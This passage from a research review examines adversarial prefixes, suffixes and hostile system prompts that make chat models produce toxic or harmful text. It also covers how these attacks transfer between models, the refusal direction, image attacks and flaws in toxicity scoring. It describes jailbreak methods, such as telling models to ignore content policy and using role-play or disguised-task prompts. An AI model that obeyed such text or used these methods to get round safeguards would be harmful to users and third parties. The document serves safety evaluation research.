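The other models in the study had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. Meade and colleagues call this alignment by fine-tuning, and they trained three such models themselves, all from the base version of Llama 2-7B. The first imitated the replies of the Llama 2-7B chat model. The second, Saferpaca-7B, learned from a general set of instructions with 2,000 safety examples added. The third learned from examples that a base model had written under human guidelines.

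Without an attack, these models looked nearly as safe as the preference-trained ones. Averaged over five sets of harmful requests, the imitation model gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time, compared with 0% for the Llama 2-7B chat model and 1% for Starling. But they were much more vulnerable to attack. GCG succeeded against them within its first few steps, and suffixes found on other models also worked on some of them. Suffixes transferred often to Saferpaca-7B but almost never to the Llama 2-7B chat model, even though both started from the same base model.

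Suffixes found on fine-tuned models also worked on new kinds of requests, including a set of 178 requests for hate speech. The hate speech requests are the part of the study closest to toxic text, although the user still had to ask for the abuse.

It is less clear that preference training itself made the difference. OpenChat-3.5 had no preference training for safety, yet it also resisted suffixes from other models. One possible reason is the system prompt. Meade and colleagues gave OpenChat, Starling and Llama 2 a long prompt that forbids harmful, racist and toxic answers, and gave Vicuna and Guanaco a short one that asks for helpful and polite answers. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma resisted without one, and Saferpaca-7B was vulnerable even though it was trained with the long prompt. The amount of safety training also differed, since Meta did far more to train Llama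 2 to refuse than use 2,000 examples. A fairer test would give both methods the same data.

### Moving prefixes between chat models

Meade and colleagues tested only suffixes, but *Beyond Suffixes* includes transfer results for prefixes. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered when the string came before the request. The paper counts successes with the string in either position, so the table excludes requests that worked only when the string was moved to the end.

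| Prefix found on | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 | 21% | 60% | 43% | 0% | 48% |
| Mistral | 3% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 52% |
| Llama 2 | 13% | 0% | 36% | 35% | 54% |
| Vicuna | 9% | 1% | 25% | 0% | 83% |

Whether a prefix worked depended much more on the target model than on the model it was found on. Prefixes from the other four models never worked on Llama 2 and hardly ever on Qwen2.5, but they worked on Vicuna about half the time. Prefixes found on DeepSeek succeeded on only 10% of requests to DeepSeek but on 53% of those to Vicuna.

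Prefixes made for Qwen2.5 succeeded 60% of the time, but a tester who used only prefixes transferred from other models would have concluded that it was very safe. A low score with transferred prefixes is therefore poor evidence that a model can resist an attack.

Vicuna's results may depend little on the particular strings. Prefixes from four quite different models had almost the same success rate on it. Suffixes from those models worked on only 15% to 25% of requests when placed at the end, but moving them to the front made them work on another 36% to 49%. Perhaps Vicuna is more likely to comply when almost any strange text comes first. Putting random tokens in front of the requests would test this, but the study reports no such control. It also gives no success rates without an attack, so Mistral may have complied with some requests that it would have answered anyway.

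### Toxic prompts on six other models

All of these chat-model results concern compliance. The most detailed results on toxicity come from Shelar and Desell, who used *ToxSearch* to evolve readable whole prompts, rather than prefixes, on Llama 3.1 8B. They sent the 437 most successful prompts from all their runs once to each of six other models and scored the replies with Perspective API.

| Model | Average toxicity | Fall from source | Refusals |
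|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (source) | 0.342 | – | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 30% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 39% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 44% | 25.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 45% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 45% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 54% | 43.9% |

The paper labels both 0.193 and 0.158 as Llama 3.2 1B scores, but its discussion shows that 0.158 is the score for the 3B model. The abstract says toxicity fell by roughly half on most models, but for most of them the fall was slightly less than that. The conclusion says transfer was strongest within the Llama family, but Qwen and Mistral had the highest scores in these results.

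The true loss in transfer is probably smaller than the table shows. Shelar and Desell scored each prompt only once on the source model and kept the highest scorers, so selection probably inflated the source scores, as with EvoTox's winning scores.

Refusals also affect the comparison. If the average for Llama 3.2 3B includes refusals and these scored close to zero, its other replies must have averaged about 0.28, which is higher than Qwen's average. Llama may therefore resist these prompts mainly by refusing more often rather than by giving less toxic answers.

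All of the averages are well below the usual threshold of 0.5. The highest scores on the six models ranged from 0.40 to 0.54, so at least one prompt crossed the threshold on a new model, but this was rare.

### Shared data and shared tokens

Models that learn from the same data can acquire the same weaknesses. The clearest example comes from a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Wallace and colleagues took pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first and added "nobody" to the start of the second. Accuracy on these pairs fell from about 90% to 0.5% or less on three models, including one that they had not used in the search for the word. In the training data, "nobody" appears mostly in contradictions, so all three models had learned to treat it as a sign of contradiction. The researchers could also choose effective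 words from the training data alone. For example, adding "no" cut one model's accuracy to 2%.

Shared training data could explain the transfer from GPT-2 to OPT in a similar way. If the trigger works because it resembles hostile web text, it should affect any base model trained on enough of that text.

Zou and colleagues offer a related explanation for their success with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, so a weakness in Vicuna might also exist in ChatGPT. The imitation model built by Meade and colleagues tests this idea, because it was trained on replies from the Llama 2-7B chat model. They searched for suffixes on 21 models and groups of models, including this one, and almost nothing they found on models other than Llama 2-7B transferred to it. Imitation alone is therefore not enough for transfer, at least when the original model has much stronger safety training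 than its imitator.

Another possible explanation is the *tokeniser*, the program that splits text into tokens. A nonsense string is a sequence of particular tokens, and another tokeniser may split it differently. Subhash and colleagues observed transfer among several models with the same tokenisation method. But a shared tokeniser is not enough, because Vicuna and both sizes of Llama 2 share one and suffixes failed to transfer from Vicuna to Llama 2. It is not necessary either, since prefixes found on Qwen2.5 worked on 21% of requests to DeepSeek, which splits text differently, and were more effective there than prefixes found on DeepSeek itself.

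### Nonsense and readable text

Readable text might transfer better than nonsense because other models probably interpret it in roughly the same way. *ToxSearch* seems to support this, since its prompts kept between 46% and 70% of their toxicity score while many GCG suffixes lost all their effect. But its prompts were questions about subjects such as discrimination and exploitation, and answers on these subjects may score higher than average whichever model writes them. Shelar and Desell also don't report how the six models answered the original questions, so we can't tell how much the evolved wording added. A fair comparison would use readable and nonsense prefixes that work equally well on the source model.

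Nonsense strings can also contain meaningful parts. One suffix that Meade and colleagues found on Gemma-7B included the name Yoda, and Gemma gave harmful instructions in the style of the *Star Wars* character. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) reports that suffixes transfer better from Llama 2 and Mistral to Vicuna and GPT-3.5 when the method for finding them favours tokens related to the format of an answer. The paper suggests that these tokens help a suffix generalise, perhaps because they depend less on the subject of any one request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports high success rates for suffixes moved unchanged from Llama 2 or Vicuna to other open models and GPT-3.5. The results may not hold for the leading chatbots of 2026, because GPT-3.5 was already old when these two papers appeared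 and the newest open models in any of these transfer experiments date from 2024.

### Pushing a model away from refusal

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked inside the models for the cause of transfer. They used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes for each of four aligned models, then tested every suffix on requests it had not been optimised for.

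Their explanation depends on the *refusal direction*. To find it, they average a model's internal representations of many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Earlier research by Arditi and colleagues had found that adding this direction to a harmless request makes a model refuse it, while subtracting it from a harmful one makes refusal less likely. Ball and colleagues measure how far a suffix moves a request away from refusal:

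push = a(request) · v − a(request with suffix) · v

Here v is the refusal direction and a is the model's representation of the text.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses whenever a · v is above 2. One request starts at 5 and a milder one at 3.5. A suffix with a push of 2 lowers them to 3 and 1.5, so it fails on the first request but works on the second. In practice, Ball and colleagues found that some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

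Suffixes with a stronger push transferred to more requests, and requests that started closer to refusal were harder to attack. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model.

Most of this analysis concerns transfer between requests on one model, but it may also help explain transfer between models. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, worked better on Qwen2.5 than suffixes found on Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2. In *Beyond Suffixes*, prefixes found on Llama 2 worked on 54% of requests to Vicuna, but none of the prefixes found on Vicuna worked on Llama 2. A search on a model that refuses firmly has to find a string that pushes strongly away from refusal, and that push may be more than enough to work on a weaker model. This assumes that the string also pushes strongly on the weaker model, which may not hold because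 each model has its own refusal direction.

The refusal direction can't explain the transfer from GPT-2 to OPT-350M, because neither model had learned to refuse.

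## How are adversarial prefixes used in toxicity tests, and when do the scores mislead?

The usual test runs a model twice on the same prompts, once with the prefix and once without it, and compares the toxicity of the replies. Some prompts are much riskier than others, and using the same ones both times keeps that from distorting the comparison. For n prompts t₁ to tₙ and a prefix a, the measured effect is

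Δ = (1/n) × Σ [ T(a followed by tᵢ) − T(tᵢ) ]

T is whatever the tester measures for each prompt. It could be the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations, or 1 if any of them passes the threshold and 0 if none does.

Δ can be negative, because some prefixes make the replies milder. Meade and colleagues counted negative results as zero in their transfer tests, which pushes averages up. For example, if a string has no effect, but chance produces a rise of three points in one run and a fall of three in the next, the average should be zero. Counting the fall as zero makes the average 1.5.

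A rise in toxicity doesn't prove that there is anything special about the prefix. In *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) tried to make the continuations of OPT-6.7B, a base model, less toxic by starting each prompt with a sentence that described the text after it as free of stereotypes, threats, sexual content and profanity. Instead, the average toxicity score rose from 0.152 to 0.200 on randomly chosen prompts and from 0.375 to 0.441 on very toxic ones. Perhaps mentioning these things was enough to make them more likely. A tester can check for such effects by adding a third run, with ordinary or random text of the same length in place of the prefix.

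### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under hostile instructions

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a large comparison of this kind on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, all from a group the dataset marks as especially likely to produce toxic text, and 1,200 randomly chosen non-toxic prompts.

In the ordinary condition, the system prompt described a helpful assistant and the user's message asked the model to continue the text. In the hostile condition, both also told the model to ignore OpenAI's content policy and human morals, and encouraged rude and toxic language. In the user's message, these instructions came before the prompt, so they were an adversarial prefix in the strict sense. But the system prompt also changed, so the test can't separate the effects of the two changes. The researchers wrote the instructions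 by hand, without a search.

The models generated 25 continuations of up to 150 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API scored each continuation. The table also includes the largest of three GPT-3 base models, which received the prompts without instructions.

| Model | Instructions | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
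|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 0.84 | 100% | 0.43 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 0.37 | 32% | 0.13 | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 0.38 | 31% | 0.11 | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Hostile | 0.86 | 98% | 0.76 | 99% |
| GPT-4 | Hostile | 0.94 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% |

GPT-4 wrote something toxic for about four of the 1,200 non-toxic prompts when given ordinary instructions, but for practically all of them when given hostile instructions.

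Both chat models also did worse under hostile instructions than GPT-3 did on the non-toxic prompts. GPT-3 never received the hostile instructions, so this comparison doesn't show that it was the safer model.

A toxicity probability near 100% also doesn't show how often a model produces toxic text. If every prompt carries the same risk, a 17% chance of toxicity per continuation is enough for 99% of prompts to produce at least one toxic text in 25. So we can't tell from the table whether GPT-3.5 was toxic in most of its replies or in one out of six. A stronger attack could also barely score higher. Expected maximum toxicity still differs between the two models, at 0.76 and 0.91 on non-toxic prompts, but it too depends only on the worst of the 25 texts.

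The test may also measure how well a model follows instructions, because the prompts openly ask for rude language. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 because it follows instructions more precisely. Zhang and colleagues also found GPT-4 more toxic when they asked the same two versions for insults in 20 literary styles. GPT-4's replies had an average toxicity score of 0.478, compared with 0.334 for GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to refusals, because GPT-3.5 answered only 86% of the requests. But even if every refusal scored zero, the requests GPT-3.5 did answer would average only about 0.39. Refusals therefore explain less than half of the gap, and GPT-4 seems to have been better at writing insults.

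The result still matters, because an operator could turn either model into an abusive chatbot with a few plain sentences. But this failure differs from GPT-2's, which produced racist text after six tokens that contained no request.

### Thirty-three ways to ask

The 100% figures come from that one set of hostile instructions. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote 33 system prompts to see which kinds worked best. They tested them on only the toxic prompts and took one continuation of each, with the temperature at 0 so that the output had little randomness.

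The system prompts fell into four groups. Some told the model to break the rules or swear. Others gave it a role, such as a rude person or a badly behaved chatbot. A third group disguised the job as another task, such as a game that awarded points for offensive answers, and the last asked for replies in the form of a computer program. The plain instructions worked best on average, although the most effective prompt combined them with a role. The researchers suggest that the models had more trouble following long, complicated role-plays. Even with the disguised tasks and the programs, GPT-4 had an average score of about 0.6, so its ordinary replies were often toxic, at least after toxic prompts.

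The three most effective prompts all told the model to add swear words. Perspective API tends to give profanity a high toxicity score, so a model could score high on this test by swearing without being hostile to anyone. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how Perspective API scores profanity.

The researchers also tried to build harder task prompts. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue the toxic prompts, cut the resulting sentences in half, and kept the 1,200 most toxic second halves from each model. GPT-4's set had an average toxicity score of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for the original prompts. Yet the new prompts made the chat models look safer under ordinary instructions. GPT-4's toxicity probability fell from 31% on the original prompts to 19% on its own set, and GPT-3.5's fell from 32% to 13%. The researchers think the models refused more often because the prompts were so obviously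 offensive.

Under hostile instructions, GPT-4 scored 100% on both the original and new prompts, and its expected maximum toxicity rose from 0.94 to 0.95. This is very little support for the claim that the new prompts are more effective, although GPT-3's score rose a bit more, from 0.84 to 0.90.

### The same instructions in ten other languages

In *XTRUST*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) reused the hostile instructions almost word for word and got nearly the opposite result. They translated the test into ten languages with Google Translate and ran it on five models, including the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 (listed as ChatGPT) and GPT-4. The table gives toxicity scores on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over 200 test items and then over the languages.

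| Model | Ordinary instructions | Hostile instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2 7B | 20.6 | 17.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 15.5 | 14.3 |
| Davinci | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| ChatGPT | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4 | 9.4 | 4.3 |

The hostile instructions lowered the average score for four models and did not change the fifth's. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models detect jailbreak attempts. Refusals probably explain some of the drop, and OpenAI had released newer versions of both its chat models by then. But the score also fell by half for Davinci, an older OpenAI model that probably had much less safety training. In Arabic, the hostile instructions raised every model's score, including GPT-4's from 1.3 to 6.3. A general ability to detect jailbreaks should have worked in Arabic too, unless the models were worse at detecting them in that language.

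The results also disagree because the two tests measure different things. Suppose a model gives 25 mild replies, all scoring 0.10. With hostile instructions, it refuses 23 times, scoring 0.02 each time, and writes two abusive replies that score 0.90 each. The average falls from 0.10 to 0.09, which Li and colleagues would report as a slight improvement. The maximum rises from 0.10 to 0.90, which Wang and colleagues would report as a large increase in toxicity. So the multilingual results contradict the earlier ones less directly than they seem to. The multilingual test also leaves out English, the only language in the earlier test.

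Some of the multilingual results call for caution. The paper describes Korean as the language in which the attacks were most effective, but in its table every model except ChatGPT had a lower Korean score under the hostile instructions. ChatGPT scored exactly 0 in Korean and Russian under both sets of instructions. Perspective API rarely gives ordinary text a score of exactly 0, so these zeros may reflect missing replies or failed scoring.

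Davinci's first place is doubtful as well. It had the lowest toxicity in the study, but it answered only 8% of questions correctly on a yes-or-no test about illegal acts, where guessing would get about half right. A model that far below chance must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its continuations may have been harmless because they were incoherent, and toxicity scores don't measure whether text makes sense.

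### Why a fixed set of prefixes goes stale

A published attack can stop working within months. Zhang and colleagues tried a jailbreak from earlier research that split a hateful request into two harmless-looking pieces and asked the model to join them as part of a programming task. ChatGPT joined the pieces but refused to go further once the request was assembled. The researchers believe OpenAI had fixed the weakness after the earlier paper came out. When they tried newer jailbreaks shared online, ChatGPT answered even a harmless prompt about financial advice with abuse.

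A tester with only the older attack would have called ChatGPT safe. The newer ones showed that it wasn't.

Assigning roles had also become less effective. Earlier studies had reported that giving ChatGPT a persona could make it several times more toxic. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the roles of five foul-mouthed film and television characters, its average toxicity score rose only from 0.543 to 0.581 on requests for insults, and from 0.104 to 0.126 on ten random prompts. Some roles made the insults milder. Yet the same version of GPT-4 wrote toxic text for every prompt when given the instructions used by Wang and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues averaged their scores, while Wang and colleagues used the worst of 25 replies, but the choice of hostile text clearly matters as well.

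Old prefixes can also fail on models that were never patched against them. Each prefix is on the list because it worked on a model that existed at the time. Since prefixes often transfer badly, a fixed list favours every model released after it. If scores on the list fall from year to year, the models may be getting safer or the prefixes may just be becoming less effective, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

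A tester can guard against this by running a new search on each model with the same budget. ToxSearch and EvoTox can do this because they evolve their prompts against the model under test. The tester can also rerun the old prefixes on the old model, if it is still available. If they no longer work there, something in the test set-up has changed.

When a toxicity test runs a new search for adversarial prefixes, the score depends on both the model and the search, so a low score may only mean that the search was weak. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved only 31% of the test cases that Carlini and colleagues knew to be solvable.

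Fixed lists of prefixes are still useful for checking that a known weakness hasn't come back after an update, but they can't show that a model has no other weaknesses.

### What the scorer counts

Even a well-chosen prefix produces misleading results if the scorer mislabels the replies. The crudest scorers, like the word search that Carlini and colleagues used, check only for certain words and ignore their context. The researchers found fewer than ten questionable cases among the outputs they read. One was the reply that passed off its swearing as a joke. In another, Vicuna followed an abusive message with a bracketed note that such language was inappropriate. Whether these are errors depends on the purpose of the test. The user still sees the abuse, but a developer may care that the model took it back. Because attacks on Vicuna succeeded at most 8% of the time, even a few doubtful cases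 could matter, and the researchers warn that the definition of toxicity will need more care once attacks work better.

A classifier scores the whole text but can make the same kind of mistake. Zhang and colleagues found 13 replies that scored above 0.5 in their large set of everyday prompts. Some were real insults that the user had asked for. Others were harmless answers to questions about language, such as a request for a word to replace "stupid".

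Refusals may also get fairly high scores. Shelar and Desell used 437 prompts in their transfer test, all of which scored at least 0.279 on the source model. They also count 25 of that model's replies as refusals. If these were among the scored replies, a model can refuse and still score at least 0.279, perhaps because it names the abuse it won't write.

Comparisons between languages are especially unreliable. In the test with 20 requests for insults, GPT-4's German replies averaged 0.602 and its English ones 0.406. After GPT-3.5 translated the German replies into English, they averaged 0.395. Perspective API could be giving German text higher scores than equivalent English text, or the translation could have softened the insults. On another set of prompts, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 "translate" English replies into English, which simply paraphrased them, and the average fell from 0.421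 to 0.251. The scores don't show how much each effect contributed, so the differences between languages that Li and colleagues report may also come partly from the scorer.

Evaluators also have to choose which text to score, and the choice can greatly change the result. Pei and colleagues tested their method for reducing toxicity on very toxic prompts. When they scored only the continuations, the method lowered the average score by about 20%, from 0.375 to 0.299. When they scored each prompt together with its continuation, the average fell by only 2%, from 0.757 to 0.742, because the prompts were so toxic that the continuations had little effect on the score.

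Scoring the prefix, prompt and continuation together would hide the effect of an adversarial prefix on toxic prompts. With harmless prompts and an offensive prefix, it would overstate the effect, because the scorer would count the attacker's words as the model's. In both cases, the tester should score the continuation alone. Scores for the full text are still a useful addition, because a continuation that is harmless by itself can be hateful as the end of a particular sentence.

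### When the scorer changes

A company can update an online classifier at any time, and the same text may then get a different score. Small changes matter most near the threshold. If a prompt's worst continuation scored 0.52 last year and scores 0.48 today, expected maximum toxicity has barely changed, but the prompt now counts as clean instead of toxic. A tester who compares a new model's scores with published scores for an old one may therefore mistake an update to the classifier for a difference between the models.

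For Perspective API, the problem will become permanent when the service closes at the end of 2026, because nobody will then be able to score a new model with the classifier behind most of the results described here, including those of Wang and colleagues. Jigsaw handled requests for access and higher quotas only until February, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Results that compare a model with and without a prefix will remain meaningful if the same version of the classifier scored both sets of replies. Comparisons across studies are harder to preserve. Researchers who saved the generated texts, not just the scores, can rescore them with a new classifier and compare old and new models on one scale. Those who still have access to the old classifier could also run both classifiers on the same texts before the end of the year. These texts should include replies produced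 under attack, because two classifiers that agree on ordinary comments may disagree on unusual ones. Researchers should not assume that the 0.5 threshold carries over to another classifier, where a score of 0.5 may mean something quite different.

### Lucky draws

A search can mislead even with a perfect scorer, because replies to the same prompt vary. ToxSearch generates one reply to each new prompt, at a temperature of 0.7, and uses that reply's score as the prompt's score. Prompts that reach 70% of the best score so far become "elite", and the program builds new prompts from them. Because it never retests a prompt, one unusually toxic reply can keep a weak prompt in the elite group and raise the score that other prompts need to join it.

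Suppose a search tests 50 equally effective prompts and scores one reply to each. Any reply has a 10% chance of scoring 0.6 and otherwise scores 0.2, so the true average is 0.24. About five prompts will score 0.6 by chance, and the search keeps those and reports an average of 0.6. If the same five prompts are then tested on an exact copy of the model, they will average about 0.24. Their toxicity appears to fall by 60% on the second model, although the two models are identical.

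Shelar and Desell could send the 437 prompts to the source model again and score the new replies to find out how much of the fall in their transfer test came from selection.

Chance can also hide a prompt that really is better. Suppose one of the 50 prompts is replaced with one whose replies score 0.6 half the time and 0.2 the other half, for a true average of 0.40. Its only reply has an even chance of scoring 0.2, in which case the search discards the prompt. If the reply scores 0.6, the prompt looks the same as the five or so ordinary prompts that got lucky.

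Resampling fixes most of this. The tester draws 20 new replies for each of the six leading prompts, which takes 120 queries instead of the 1,000 needed for all 50. The ordinary prompts will now average about 0.24 and the good one about 0.40, and with 20 replies each, chance will seldom reverse their order. But resampling can't recover the good prompt if the first round eliminated it, so a cautious search would draw two or three replies per prompt from the start.

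The winning prefix's average over those 20 replies is still slightly too high, because the tester used that average to pick it. The tester should publish an average over replies that weren't used to choose the prefix. If the prefix is meant to work on any input, those replies should also be to new prompts.

If ToxSearch records a score of 0.60, the model did write that text, even if only by chance, so a developer knows that such a reply is possible. One reply can be enough for Shelar and Desell's stated aim of finding the worst-case risk, but it would be a mistake to treat its score as typical of what the prompt produces.

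### What a report should include

Readers need to know where a prefix came from to interpret its success rate. A 30% rate means something different for hand-written instructions to be rude, a nonsense string optimised on the model under test, and a string taken from another model.

The search budget matters just as much, and it should include the prefixes that failed. A model that is toxic in 2% of its continuations, whatever comes before the prompt, has a toxicity probability of about 40% with 25 continuations. If a tester tries five prefixes that have no effect and counts a prompt as a success when any of them yields a toxic continuation, each prompt gets 125 continuations and the figure rises to 92%. Readers can allow for this only if they know about all five prefixes.

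The report should also include the number of continuations per prompt, their maximum length and the temperature. A longer text has more room for something toxic, and Wang and colleagues allowed 150 tokens where RealToxicityPrompts uses 20. But longer texts can also score lower. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for insults of about 500 words instead of letting it choose the length, the average score fell from 0.478 to 0.382. Because the scorer may change or disappear, the report should give its name and version, or at least the dates of scoring, and ideally include the scored texts.

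A complete report also includes the results without the prefix. In a made-up example of such a report, the testers used 5,000 queries to search for a prefix on the model itself and kept one. They then tried it on 1,000 new prompts, with 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each, and scored everything in the same week with one version of an open classifier. The toxicity probability was 31% with the prefix, 6% without it, and 8% with random words of the same length. Without the random-word result, readers would have attributed an increase of 25 points to the search instead of 23.

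## How far apart are typical and worst-case toxicity in deployed models?

Let p(x) be the probability that a model's reply to the prompt x is toxic. Typical-case toxicity is the average of p(x) over the prompts people actually send. Worst-case toxicity is its highest value over all the prompts the tester allows:

typical = E[ p(x) ], with x drawn from users' prompts

worst = max p(x), over all allowed x

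A chatbot's typical toxicity is a poor guide to its worst-case toxicity, and vice versa. For example, two hypothetical chatbots each receive a million different prompts. The first has a 0.1% chance of replying with abuse to any of them, so its typical and worst-case toxicity are both 0.1%. The second always replies with abuse to one particular prompt and never to the others, so its typical toxicity is only 0.0001% but its worst-case toxicity is 100%.

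Typical and worst-case toxicity both depend on more than the model. A homework helper and a chatbot on a hostile forum receive different prompts, so the same model can have a different typical rate in each. The worst case depends on which prompts the tester allows. If every prompt is allowed, the worst case is not very informative, because a model that follows the instruction "repeat this sentence" can repeat an insult. It becomes informative when the tester rules out such prompts, for example by allowing only a 20-token prefix without offensive words in front of harmless questions.

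Expected maximum toxicity measures the worst reply to each prompt, whereas an attacker looks for the worst prompt. It is therefore not a worst case in this sense, although *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test, describes it as the toxicity of a model's "worst-case generations".

### What a failed attack proves

If a prefix produces toxic text in 60% of a large set of newly sampled replies, worst-case toxicity is at least about 60%. A failed attack is only weak evidence that worst-case toxicity is low, because the search may have missed a prefix that works.

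Carlini and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving search programs problems with known solutions. They started with pieces of text, such as "Barack", after which GPT-2 almost always predicts the same token. They put every possible short token sequence in front of each piece, or a million random ones if there were too many, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. They then chose a target output with a probability of about one in a million. They had already seen one sequence produce this target, so a solution existed, and any other sequence that produced it would also count.

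The targets were harmless, but the task was otherwise the same as an adversarial prefix's, which is to change the output when fixed text sits between the prefix and that output. The programs could choose 2 to 20 tokens, depending on the test. The researchers then made the task easier by allowing more.

| Tokens allowed | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
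| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a toxic prefix of a certain length, and runs a program that finds 11.1% of such prefixes. If the program finds nothing, then by Bayes' rule the chance that one exists falls only to about 47%. With the 30.6% success rate, it would fall to 41%. A real aligned model may be harder to search than GPT-2, in which case a failed search would lower the chance even less.

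Carlini and colleagues rarely got Vicuna to write a toxic word using ARCA and GBDA. Because the same attacks had also failed on many problems known to be solvable, they concluded that the attacks were too weak to show whether alignment had made Vicuna robust. They conjectured that a better search would succeed, and GCG, which Zou and colleagues published the same year, did make Vicuna produce most of the target harmful strings.

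### Images as adversarial input

Carlini and colleagues also based their conjecture on models that accept an image along with text. These models convert the image into embeddings that the language model can process. An attacker can adjust the pixels by following the gradient directly, which isn't possible with tokens.

They started with an image of random noise and adjusted it for up to 500 steps to make the model more likely to begin its response with a toxic phrase. The phrases came from the same collection as in the text attacks, and the accompanying questions were harmless. The attack succeeded every time on all four systems tested: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. One of the models normally wrote a mild complaint when a user asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, but wrote a stream of abuse when the request came with an adversarial image.

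Mini GPT-4 uses Vicuna as its language model and leaves Vicuna's weights unchanged. Text placed before a question had made Vicuna write the target words at most 6% of the time, while images made Mini GPT-4 write them 100% of the time. Most of the apparent safety therefore came from the difficulty of searching over text. But the image attack doesn't prove that equally effective text exists, because an image can produce embeddings that match no token. Worst-case toxicity may therefore be higher with images than with text, and a company that adds image input to a chatbot has to measure it again.

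### Does a bad prompt always exist?

No search can cover every prompt, but *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) offers a proof. Its abstract states that, within the paper's framework, any behaviour a model has some finite probability of showing can be triggered by a prompt, and that longer prompts make the behaviour more likely.

They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

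P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Before the model has read anything, the bad component has the weight α, which may be tiny. A prompt s changes the weight by Bayes' rule:

new weight = αP₋(s) / [ αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s) ]

Text that is much more likely under the bad component therefore shifts the model towards that component. Suppose α is one in a million and each hostile sentence is 150 times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. The bad component's weight is then about 2% after two such sentences, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. If α were a million times smaller, six sentences would still bring the weight to 92%.

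The theorem gives a prompt length, in sentences, that is enough to bring the model's expected behaviour within ε of a chosen bad level:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here β is a lower bound on how well each further sentence distinguishes the two components, measured as an average log ratio. In the example, β is about 5. The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so if bad behaviour becomes a million times rarer, the attacker needs to add only a little more text.

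Wolf and colleagues also tested this on Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they trained a copy on statements showing an undesirable trait and used the copy's output as prompts. A few sentences were enough to make the original model show the trait. Adding a system prompt that asked for good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence. The traits were disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't measure toxicity.

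The theorem assumes more than a non-zero probability of abuse. A model that ignores its input and writes an insult in one reply out of a million has a non-zero probability of being abusive, yet no prompt makes abuse more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no component that stays bad. The probability of ten insults in a row would be 10⁻⁶⁰, and it would keep falling for longer runs, whereas with a component that always insults, the probability of a run of any length would be at least α.

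The theorem requires a non-zero probability of bad text, a condition nearly all language models meet because they normally give every token some probability. It also requires the bad component to remain bad after every prompt and to stay distinguishable from the good one as the text gets longer. This is plausible for a base model, which tends to continue hostile text in the same spirit, but less obvious for a model trained to recover after a harmful passage.

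Even when the assumptions hold and such a prompt exists, it may be hard to find. The proof builds the prompt by sampling from P₋, which an attacker can't do. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this and point to their trained copy as a practical substitute. But text sampled from a hostile component will usually be hostile, so an input filter might catch the long hostile passages the theorem covers. The theorem concerns the maximum over all prompts, and doesn't show that a harmless-looking prefix can have the same effect.

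In a side result from Wolf and colleagues' experiments, β was about five times larger for the aligned Llama 2 than for its base model. They conjecture that alignment may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. If so, safety training would lower typical toxicity much more than worst-case toxicity. The evidence covers only two traits and comes from trained copies instead of true components.

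### Toxic replies without a search

Language models can produce toxic text without an attacker. Gehman and colleagues had five base models generate text from only a start-of-text marker. For each model, the expected highest toxicity score passed 0.5 within 100 texts, and for most it passed 0.9 within 1,000.

When GPT-2 generated 25 texts without a prompt, the chance that at least one was toxic was 33%, which implies a rate of about 1.6% per text. This conversion is more reliable than the one for RealToxicityPrompts, where the risk varies by prompt, because every text here starts from the same empty prompt. The rate is about 2.6% for non-toxic web prompts and 63% for the racist trigger, so most of the gap is between ordinary prompts and the optimised one.

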